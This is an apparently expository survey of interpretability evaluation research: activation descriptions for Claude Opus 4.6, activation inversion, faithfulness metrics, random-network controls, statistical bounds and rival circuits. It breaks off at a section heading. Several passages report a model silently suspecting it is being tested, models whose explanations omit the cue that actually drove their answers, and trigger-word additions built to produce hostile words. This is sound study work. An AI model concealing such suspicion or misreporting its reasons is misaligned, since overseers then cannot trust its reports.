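An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Opus gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, and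 a separate method for tracing influences between features supported this.

They also tested some descriptions by intervening. When Opus was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones. They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two activations to the model's state. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one didn't change the rhyme.

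A second intervention is better evidence because the edited description didn't contain the desired answer. The model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that increased odd answers more than a random direction did. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

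To check the claim that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, researchers used three manipulations that should affect this suspicion, such as making the prompts more realistic. The descriptions changed in the expected direction. This result supports using the descriptions to compare conditions during an audit, but it doesn't support interpreting a rate of 20% as a 20% level of suspicion.

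### More training can make descriptions less useful

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers for NLAs on the language model Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model sees 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the misleading square and see whether the answer changes. A judge then tries to work out from the NLA's description whether the square caused the error.

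Scores on this test rose during the first 100 training steps but not over the next 400. Two other tests involved identifying a method for solving a maths problem and the period in which a book was written. Scores on both fell after the first 100 steps, even though the rebuilding continued to improve. A team that chose its NLA by rebuilding error alone could therefore pick one that is worse for its purpose.

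The descriptions still contained information that was hard to get by questioning the model. Qwen3-8B usually guessed a book's period, or an essay writer's native language, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims directly. For the last 50 training steps, they used a judge model to reward verifiably true claims about the text and penalise false ones. This improved accuracy substantially and did little harm to results on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check only claims about the text, so the gain may not extend to claims about the model's reasoning.

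### Example texts that the network can check

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoid descriptions altogether. They train a model to take a direction *v* and write a text *x* that makes the original network's own activations point the same way. The score is

*s*(*v*, *x*) = max over tokens *t* of cos(*v*, *h*ₜ(*x*)),

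where *h*ₜ(*x*) is the network's activation at token *t*. Anyone can check a text by running the network on it once, without a judge or a trained reconstructor.

One prompt asked which state's flag shows a large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair". Given an activation from the end of this prompt, the method produced a sentence about a brown bear on a state flag, although the prompt never contains the word "bear". On ordinary passages, the first text it wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the target after subtracting the average activation, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

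The researchers compared the method with an NLA, the Jacobian lens at the same layer and corpus search in Qwen3.6-27B.

| Task | Example texts | NLA | Jacobian lens | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the concept behind a steering vector from ten choices | 95.8% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 61.4% |
| Name the unstated theme of a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Name the unstated intermediate step in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 20.7% | 31.5% |

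The NLA did better on the last two tasks, but its outputs were about four times as long, which gave them more chances to contain the right word. Reading the Jacobian lens at eight layers instead of one raised its score on the last task to 41.3%.

A high cosine proves that the text can produce a similar activation, but not which aspect of the text is responsible. The sentence about the bear might match because of the animal, the flag or the unfinished phrase "state flag of". An example text contains no false claims about the activation because it contains no claims about it at all, so readers must interpret the text themselves and may get it wrong.

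The generated texts can also be too narrow. When an explainer model used them to describe sparse autoencoder features, a judge given the descriptions recognised only 38% of the passages in which the features fired, compared with 71% when the descriptions were based on corpus passages. The descriptions based on generated texts were better at rejecting passages where the feature didn't fire, so they had captured part of what each feature responds to. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of variety, because training rewards only the closest match. With eight attempts, the method also failed to activate 11% of the features. Features related to lists and tables were much harder for the method than those related to topics.

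The method also works on output directions. The researchers trained small additions to the network that respond to a trigger such as "Norway" by producing words such as "rage, hate, destroy". Each addition has one direction that detects the trigger and another that it adds to the residual stream. When the trigger was an ordinary word, 69% of the texts written from the first direction named it, and 85% of those written from the second contained at least one of the words the addition produced. Both figures use whichever sign of the direction worked better. When the trigger was a three-digit code, no text named it.

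### Whether a model's account of its reasons uses the cause

When a model explains its own answer, the explanation comes from a new computation that may have no connection with the one that chose the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* tests for such a connection by adding a cause that the experimenter controls. Before each multiple-choice question, the experimenter inserts a claim that an expert judged a particular wrong option to be correct. Across 2,116 questions, this cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models in the study attributed it to the cue at most 1.8% of the time, and the fourth 6.4% of the time.

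The model could have used the cue to write the explanation without mentioning it, so the omission alone doesn't rule this out. The study therefore looks inside the network for three kinds of evidence and pairs each with a result that would undermine it.

| Apparent evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Other components of similar general importance carry as much |
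| Copying activations from the computation that chose the answer changes the explanation | Activations from a run with a different cue change it by the same amount |
| A direction identifies the cue, and editing that direction changes the output | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels changes it as much |

In the three main models, none of the evidence held up. The most convincing case was a direction that predicted the cue with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. In all three repetitions, editing this direction changed the output more than editing a random direction with similar geometry. But editing a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels, which no longer showed which option the expert had supposedly named, produced 61–76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue named.

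The fourth model passed one version of the test, but the edits compared differed in size. Changing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the model's answer, so the result might reflect that agreement instead of the cue itself. The study does not establish whether these explanations use the cue. A negative result covers only the places and interventions tested, so the explanation could still depend on the cue in some other way.

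### Testing the faithfulness metrics

Because internal tests are difficult, researchers often score self-explanations by changing the input or the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested seven such metrics on edited models. They edited one version of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both should answer "no" to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons, so the explanation that Berlin is the capital is faithful only to the first version.

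A good metric should give the faithful explanation a higher score. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs for which it does so:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*F*(faithful explanation) > *F*(unfaithful explanation)],

where *F* is the metric's score for one edited model and the sum runs over *n* pairs. Random scores would give about 50%. The four tasks covered checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several facts. In one counting question, the model has to count the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. If an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, the answer is still two.

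All seven metrics often failed to beat the random baseline on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Metrics with continuous scores did better than pass-or-fail metrics. This is partly to be expected, because the formula gives no credit for ties and pass-or-fail scores tie often.

The capital-city example suggests another reason for the failures. Under one of the metrics, written reasoning is unfaithful if cutting it short leaves the answer unchanged. Reasoning based on Berlin and reasoning based on London both lead to "no", so shortening either may have the same effect. The metric can show whether the answer depends on having some written reasoning, but it is unlikely to detect whether that reasoning gives the right cause.

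A weakness of the benchmark is that it assumes the model uses the false facts it is given. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava supplied these facts in the prompt and used explanations written to match them instead of the model's own. If a model ignored the supplied fact and relied on what it had learned about Paris in training, neither explanation would be faithful, and there would be no right answer to score the metric against. They therefore also checked how reliably the edits worked and tried a method that changes the model's weights.

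## Controls and sample sizes

Zaman and Srivastava knew that random scores would give a diagnosticity of about 50%, so they could see which metrics did no better than guessing. For most other scores, nobody can calculate such a baseline in advance. Descriptions of a network's features that score 0.87 may capture something the network learned, but the same method may score about as well on a network that has learned nothing. Researchers can check by running the method on such a network.

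### Random weights as a control

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made influential early use of this control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, block by block, starting at the output. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change as the weights are replaced.

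The simplest maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel affects the output, changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it traces this influence back to the pixels, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients, another method, was harder to judge by eye. A person could still make out the bird in its maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the maps' correlation with the originals had dropped to zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network.

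The result of this test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it with images of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. A picture of a single bird may be a poor test because a map of what the network uses and a map of the bird's outline will highlight many of the same pixels.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

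In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A larger language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used those descriptions to take the fuzzing test. In many settings, the scores were about the same for the trained and random models, and the gap was smallest for the largest models.

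Scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model new random numbers for each occurrence of a word, instead of the word's usual representation. This suggests that the high scores come from features that fire on particular words. A random network still processes every occurrence of "trainers" alike, so a feature can fire on that word, and a description that names the word will predict well when the feature fires. One feature of a random model, for example, fired on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

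Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some features responded to many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. The random models had almost no such features. They conclude that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

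In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the explanation method instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on ordinary language models but kept some of the autoencoder's weights at or near their random starting values. One baseline froze the directions used to rebuild the activation from the features, and another froze the weights that determine when each feature fires. A third let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

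| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are only partly random, because the rest of each autoencoder still learns. Even in the third baseline, a direction that starts at a right angle to a real feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The baselines may therefore have found some real structure, but the close scores still show that these measures can't confirm that an autoencoder has found the right features.

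Korznikov and colleagues got clearer evidence from artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four autoencoder designs on those activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The best recovered 43%.

### What a random network controls for

Testing a method on a network with random weights controls for any part of its score that comes from the input text, the network's architecture or the method's flexibility. For example, such tests showed that flexible alignment maps could reach perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on untrained models. Passing this control doesn't show that an explanation of the trained network is right, because training can also produce information that later layers never use.

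Some scores are also uninformative on a random network. Loss recovered means little if the network can't predict text. A circuit's share of the logit difference has a similar problem, because a random network has no consistent preference between the right and wrong names. For circuits, it is more useful to compare against random circuits in the same trained network, as Shi and colleagues do.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing the control to fit the question and reporting the choice.

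| Control | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Randomize all the weights | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| Keep the word representations and randomize the layers | Do the layers add anything to what the words already carry? |
| Randomize one block | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Rotate the activations at random | Does the result depend on individual units? |
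| Use a partly trained network | Does the score rise as the network learns the task? |
| Shuffle the labels | Would the method fit any labels equally well? |

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the mistake with a BERT model that has random weights, and some of the model's activations correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive.

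The paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers should state which questions *q* an explanation *e* has to answer, such as "what will the network output after this swap?", which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. The quantity to estimate is then the average error

*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(network's answer to *q*, explanation's answer to *q*)],

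where *D* is the measure of error. If the questions are interchange interventions and *D* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, IIA is 1 − *L*. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) takes a related position, that explanations are statistics summarizing a complicated function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that claims about what a component does also need questions about interventions.

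To compare a score with random networks, the paper uses

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, with 100 random networks for each task. Probes for sentiment did much better than chance at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on random networks. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. It had an *R*² of about 0.45 using only the model's word representations, before any layer had run. *R*² fell to about 0.38 after random layers and was slightly higher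 than that after the trained layers. Most of the location information the probe seemed to find was therefore already in the word representations.

A small *p* shows that training affected the score. The paper acknowledges that this is an easy test to pass, since training changes almost everything about a network.

### How many tests a score needs

Beating the control is easier to judge if the score has a margin of error. Asiaee calls the method for calculating one Certified Interventional Fidelity. Its target is the average score over all the inputs and interventions that the claim covers,

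θ = E[*Y*(*X*, *I*)],

where *X* is a random input, *I* is a random intervention and *Y* is the score of one test, between 0 and 1. An evaluator who runs *n* independent tests sees only their average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far that average is likely to be from θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)).

The evaluator therefore needs *n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) tests for a margin of ε. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.689. A margin of 2 percentage points requires 3.689 / (2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 tests. A margin of 5 points requires about 740, and a margin of 1 point about 18,400.

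Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each score lies between 0 and 1, so its bound is loose when nearly every test succeeds. If each test either passes or fails, an exact calculation gives a tighter bound. For example, an explanation with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. An evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, while Hoeffding's inequality would show only that it is below 2.2%. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million tests.

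The tests have to be independent. If an evaluator generates 3,000 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences from 15 templates, and the explanation either always works or always fails on a given template, there are only 15 independent observations. These support a claim about those templates, but if the evaluator wants to generalize to other templates of the same kind, 15 successes rule out only failure rates above about 18%. Similarly, swapping states between every pair of 1,000 inputs gives a million results, but far fewer independent ones.

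### Checking results as they arrive

These intervals are valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance, but researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good.

Suppose an explanation is right exactly half the time, and a researcher stops testing as soon as it has more successes than failures. The researcher has a 50% chance of stopping after one test and a 62.5% chance of stopping within three, because a failure followed by two successes also gives a majority. With no limit on the number of tests, the researcher will eventually get a majority of successes. Checking an interval repeatedly has the same effect, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value.

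Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the evaluator checks the results. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among an unlimited number of checks. The first gets 3.0%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34%, and so on. This makes the intervals much wider. After 2,000 tests, the margin is 7 points instead of 3, and reaching a margin of 2 points takes about 31,000 tests instead of 4,600.

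A method based on betting is more efficient. A hypothetical gambler thinks that the true score is above 90% and bets on each test at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 90%. If the score is 90% or less, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The evaluator can therefore conclude that the score is above 90% as soon as the money has grown 20-fold. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each success multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row are enough.

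### Certified scores for IOI circuits

Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Each test ran the network on an altered sentence, restored the circuit's activations from the original one, and measured how much of the lost logit difference came back. The betting method gave these results at 95% confidence:

| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Tests to show at least 90% | Tests to show at least 95% |
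|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

With the simpler confidence sequence, showing 90% recovery for the 13-head circuit took 1,875 tests, and 2,000 tests were not enough to show 95% recovery for any circuit.

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Restoring a circuit's activations is a weaker test than ablating everything else, which may be why three heads did almost as well as thirteen. Asiaee also counts recovery below 0% as 0% and recovery above 100% as 100%, because the method requires bounded scores. If a circuit recovers −100% on one sentence and 100% on another, this raises its average from 0% to 50%. If it recovers 50% and 150%, its average falls from 100% to 75%, and the scores no longer show the overshoot.

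The choice of interventions can also greatly change the score. For one simplified model of a handwritten-digit classifier, fidelity was 99% when each swap replaced about a tenth of the units, but 69% when each swap replaced about half. A narrow interval around the 99% figure does not indicate how faithful the model is under the larger swaps.

An evaluator can deliberately look for failures without distorting the score by weighting the tests. If one kind of swap makes up 1% of the target but 30.7% of the tests, each of those tests gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03, and the others get a weight above 1. In Asiaee's experiments, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more tests than ordinary random sampling. To show that one explanation was poor, it needed a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for random sampling. To show that another explanation was good, it needed a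 median of 3,800, compared with 1,217 for random sampling.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

An interval for one circuit is too optimistic if researchers picked that circuit because it scored best. If 100 useless candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) recognised this problem in the search for important input features. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, they treated the search as many hypothesis tests and controlled the error rate across them.

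The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates *K*. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of tests becomes

*n* ≥ ln(2*K*/δ) / (2ε²).

Because *K* is inside a logarithm, the cost grows slowly. For a margin of 2 points at 95% confidence:

| Candidates the search could choose from | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 13,200 |
| Every subset of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, about 67 million | 27,100 |
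| Every subset of GPT-2 small's 144 heads | 129,000 |

This form of the correction doesn't work for distributed alignment search, which chooses among infinitely many directions. It is simpler to finish the search and then test the winning candidate on new inputs, which needs only 4,600 tests because one candidate remains. But if the researchers revise the explanation after seeing the result and retest it on the same inputs, they are again choosing among candidates.

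### Guarantees for neuron descriptions

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) applies the same correction to descriptions of neurons in image classifiers. The methods it studies take a fixed list of concepts, score each by how well it matches the neuron's activations on a set of images, and choose the one with the highest score. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured score is within *r* of its true score, so the chosen concept's true score is at most 2*r* below the best on the list.

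If the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron fires exactly when the concept is present, then

*r* = √(ln(2*K*/δ) / (2*n*)),

where *K* is the number of concepts and *n* the number of images. With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, *r* is 2.3 points at 95% confidence, so the chosen concept is within 4.6 points of the best.

Some other scores require much more data when the concept is rare. One common score, AUROC, is the chance that the neuron responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to one without it. If only 1 image in 1,000 shows the concept, 10,000 images count as only about 10 in the formula for *r*, and the guarantee becomes useless. Accuracy avoids this problem but can be misleading. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulated cases, the concept appears in 0.1% of images and the neuron fires on 5%. Accuracy is 95%, but only 1.8% of the images that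 make the neuron fire contain the concept.

Yan and colleagues also measure how much a description depends on the particular images. They draw 100 new sets from the original images, with repeats allowed, and choose a concept for each set. They report the most frequent concepts that together account for at least 95 of the 100 choices, and calculate a minimum probability that this group contains the right concept. This calculation assumes that the right concept is on the list and truly scores higher than the others by some margin. It also treats the 100 choices as independent, but they all come from the same images, so an unrepresentative collection could bias all of them. The stated probability is therefore probably too high, although disagreement among the choices is still a useful warning.

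Both guarantees depend on what is on the list. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly detects lung opacity but responds to one hospital's markings. If the list left out hospital markings, "lung opacity" could be the best match available, and more images would only increase confidence in that wrong label.

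## When tests disagree or accept several explanations

Two explanations can both score better than every control, with narrow margins of error, and still describe different computations. Passing the test then doesn't show that either is faithful. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call a method identifiable if only one explanation of a given behaviour meets its criteria.

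### Counting the explanations of a small network

The main example used by Méloux and colleagues is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. An explanation has to include both the logical steps the network carries out and where it carries them out. Researchers usually look for one before the other, and Méloux and colleagues tried both orders.

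They first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as "A and B", that fitted the unit's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for parts of the network that implement it. One algorithm for XOR checks that "A or B" and "not both" are true, while another checks whether "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. Méloux and colleagues assigned these intermediate steps to different groups of units and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both algorithms reached 100% IIA, under a combined total of 159 different alignment maps.

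A second XOR network in the paper shows how so many readings can fit. One of its circuits has 24 readings. Under one reading, the output is true when a unit P is false. Under another, P must be false and a second unit, Q, must be true. These readings disagree only when P and Q are both false, which no input produces. Setting both units to false by hand would distinguish the two.

Other differences are only apparent. One explanation of the same network places "A or B" in one unit and "not both" in another. Another places "neither" and "both" in those units, which is the same information with true and false exchanged. The paper says its larger experiments leave out such variants, but it counts them separately in this example, so some of the totals probably overstate the real disagreement.

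Still, there are too many explanations for duplicates of this kind to account for all of them. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The counts for the first strategy are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

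Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

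### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique, because someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that reliably serves that purpose. They see the dispute about subspace patching partly in these terms.

If uniqueness does matter, choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because many explanations in their experiments were equally simple. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, or to show that the parts it leaves out have no effect. They also consider that a unique explanation may be impossible to find. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

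That comparison is less discouraging than it sounds for neural networks, because a researcher can set any unit to any value. Two explanations that assign different roles to the same unit will therefore often predict different results for some possible experiment. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network copies its input to two units and outputs "true" if either copy is true. A circuit with only the first unit matches the network on every input, and so does a circuit with only the second. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't separate them. But if an experimenter sets the first unit to true when the input is false, the network outputs "true" and the circuit without that unit outputs "false". Doing the same to the second unit rules out the other small circuit, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

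### Two subcircuits of a toy network

The series of posts that includes *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies several tests to two rival subcircuits, 34 and 44, of a tiny XOR network. Both give the right answer on all four ordinary inputs. Tests with noisy inputs, and with inputs scaled up from (0, 1) to (0, 10), did not show which was better.

When the experimenters set units that a subcircuit shares with the network to values within their normal range, subcircuit 34 followed the network's output slightly more closely than subcircuit 44 did. Extreme values were less informative, probably because the units had reached their maximum output and no longer responded. Changing units outside the subcircuits had little effect within the normal range, but setting them to extreme values made both subcircuits fail.

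Swapping states between runs on two inputs distinguished the subcircuits more clearly. The experimenters first swapped each subcircuit as a single part. For both subcircuits, putting the state from the first run into the second restored the first answer, and putting the state from the second run into the first removed it. The experimenters then swapped everything outside the subcircuit to see whether the rest of the network could restore or disrupt the answer by itself. Subcircuit 34 scored best on both of these measures.

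"Subcircuit 34" specifies only a set of units. Several different sets of connections among those units computed XOR and all received the same scores, so the tests narrowed down the units but did not determine how they work together.

### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two different circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2. After finding the first, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the network. When the researchers set every other connection to zero, each one always scored the right name above the wrong one. The circuits shared only 96 connections, though two random circuits of the same sizes would share even fewer, about 46.

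In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a single mechanism, but the 11 shared connections suggest that the circuits have something important in common. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no connections, and the 11 on their own were right more than 90% of the time.

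Chen and colleagues reduced these 11 to a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP and attention head 10.7 to the output. They conclude that none of the three is indispensable, because the full network still scored at least 99.8% with any one of them removed. But removing any two cut its accuracy to about 31%, so the network does depend on them in combination.

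The three-connection circuit may not work the way GPT-2 does. Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. The small circuit removes the inputs that normally determine where this head attends. A head that attended evenly to every word and lowered a name's score each time it appeared would lower John's score twice and Mary's once, and so favour Mary. If this happens, the circuit solves the task by a shortcut that zero ablation created.

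The number of circuits that pass also depends on how closely they have to match the network. With another search method, circuits trained only to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6.4%, while those trained to match the network's full distribution over tokens overlapped by at least 34%.

It is also common for separate groups of neurons to produce the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through "Simba" to the answer "Scar". In 28 cases across three small language models, copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to produce this change. This was true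 of 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

Circuits that look different may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest of five models, a core that most of the groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

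*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume two circuits are equivalent without testing each on the inputs used to find the other. This finding doesn't contradict the other result, which came from varying the input words.

A single faithful circuit can also combine more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) showed this by mixing examples of two tasks that a model handles differently. It proposes grouping the examples by how the model processes them and looking for a circuit in each group.

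### Checking the metrics against known explanations

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, including a gas, a processor chip and a transformer compiled from a known program. They applied the metrics to the right explanations and to deliberately wrong ones. Metrics that compared outputs, stored information or sensitivity to inputs did not reliably tell the two apart. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best.

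The team also proposed a new metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE):

CAE = E[*D*(*A*ᵢ(*Y*), α(*N*ᵢ(*Y*)))].

Here *A*ᵢ(*Y*) is the value that the algorithm gives to the variables *Y* under intervention *i*, α(*N*ᵢ(*Y*)) is the network's value in the algorithm's terms, and *D* measures the difference between them. CAE averages this difference over many interventions. Unlike IIA, it can compare intermediate values as well as outputs and can change several variables at once. Some runs also add random noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out. If those parts don't matter, the noise should have no effect.

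In six small experiments, the researchers gave the metrics explanations with one hidden error each.

| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without noise in omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a variable that can scale the output | missed | missed | caught |
| Leaves out a backup route that is normally inactive | missed | missed | caught |
| Gets an intermediate value wrong, then corrects for it | missed | caught | caught |
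| Treats a by-product as a step towards the answer | caught | caught | caught |
| Is wrong only about intermediate values that no input produces | caught | caught | caught |
| Treats a real step as a by-product | missed | caught | caught |

A swap test can miss an explanation's wrong intermediate value. Suppose the real system doubles *x* and adds 3, while the explanation triples *x*, takes two thirds of the result and adds 3. Both output 2*x* + 3. If the intermediate value in each is replaced with its value from another input, both give that input's answer. Setting the intermediate value to 6 in both reveals the difference, because the real system outputs 9 and the explanation predicts 7. This counts as an error only if the researchers fixed in advance how the system's values translate into the explanation's, since multiplying the system's value by 1.5 would make the outputs match.

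IIA's results for the last two errors are the opposite of what its usual definition suggests. IIA should miss an error that appears only at a value no input produces, because swaps between ordinary inputs should never reach that value. It should catch an explanation that treats a real step as a by-product, because swapping that step should change the system's output. Random noise in the simulated variables may account for part of the discrepancy, or the study's version of IIA may differ from the usual one. The first three rows are therefore better evidence about what IIA misses in other studies.

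About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the errors. Rare errors required more, in proportion to their rarity.

CAE's perfect record comes from errors that its own developers designed. Only two of the ten larger systems leave anything out of the explanation, so adding noise to omitted parts could make no difference in the other eight. Setting the algorithm's variables directly requires a translator, a rule that turns each value into a network state, and researchers seldom have one for language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated translator could make a bad explanation pass, just as a flexible alignment map can. Researchers can immediately start disturbing the omitted parts, which is useful because IIA missed both errors that depended on them.

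### Interpreting a conflict

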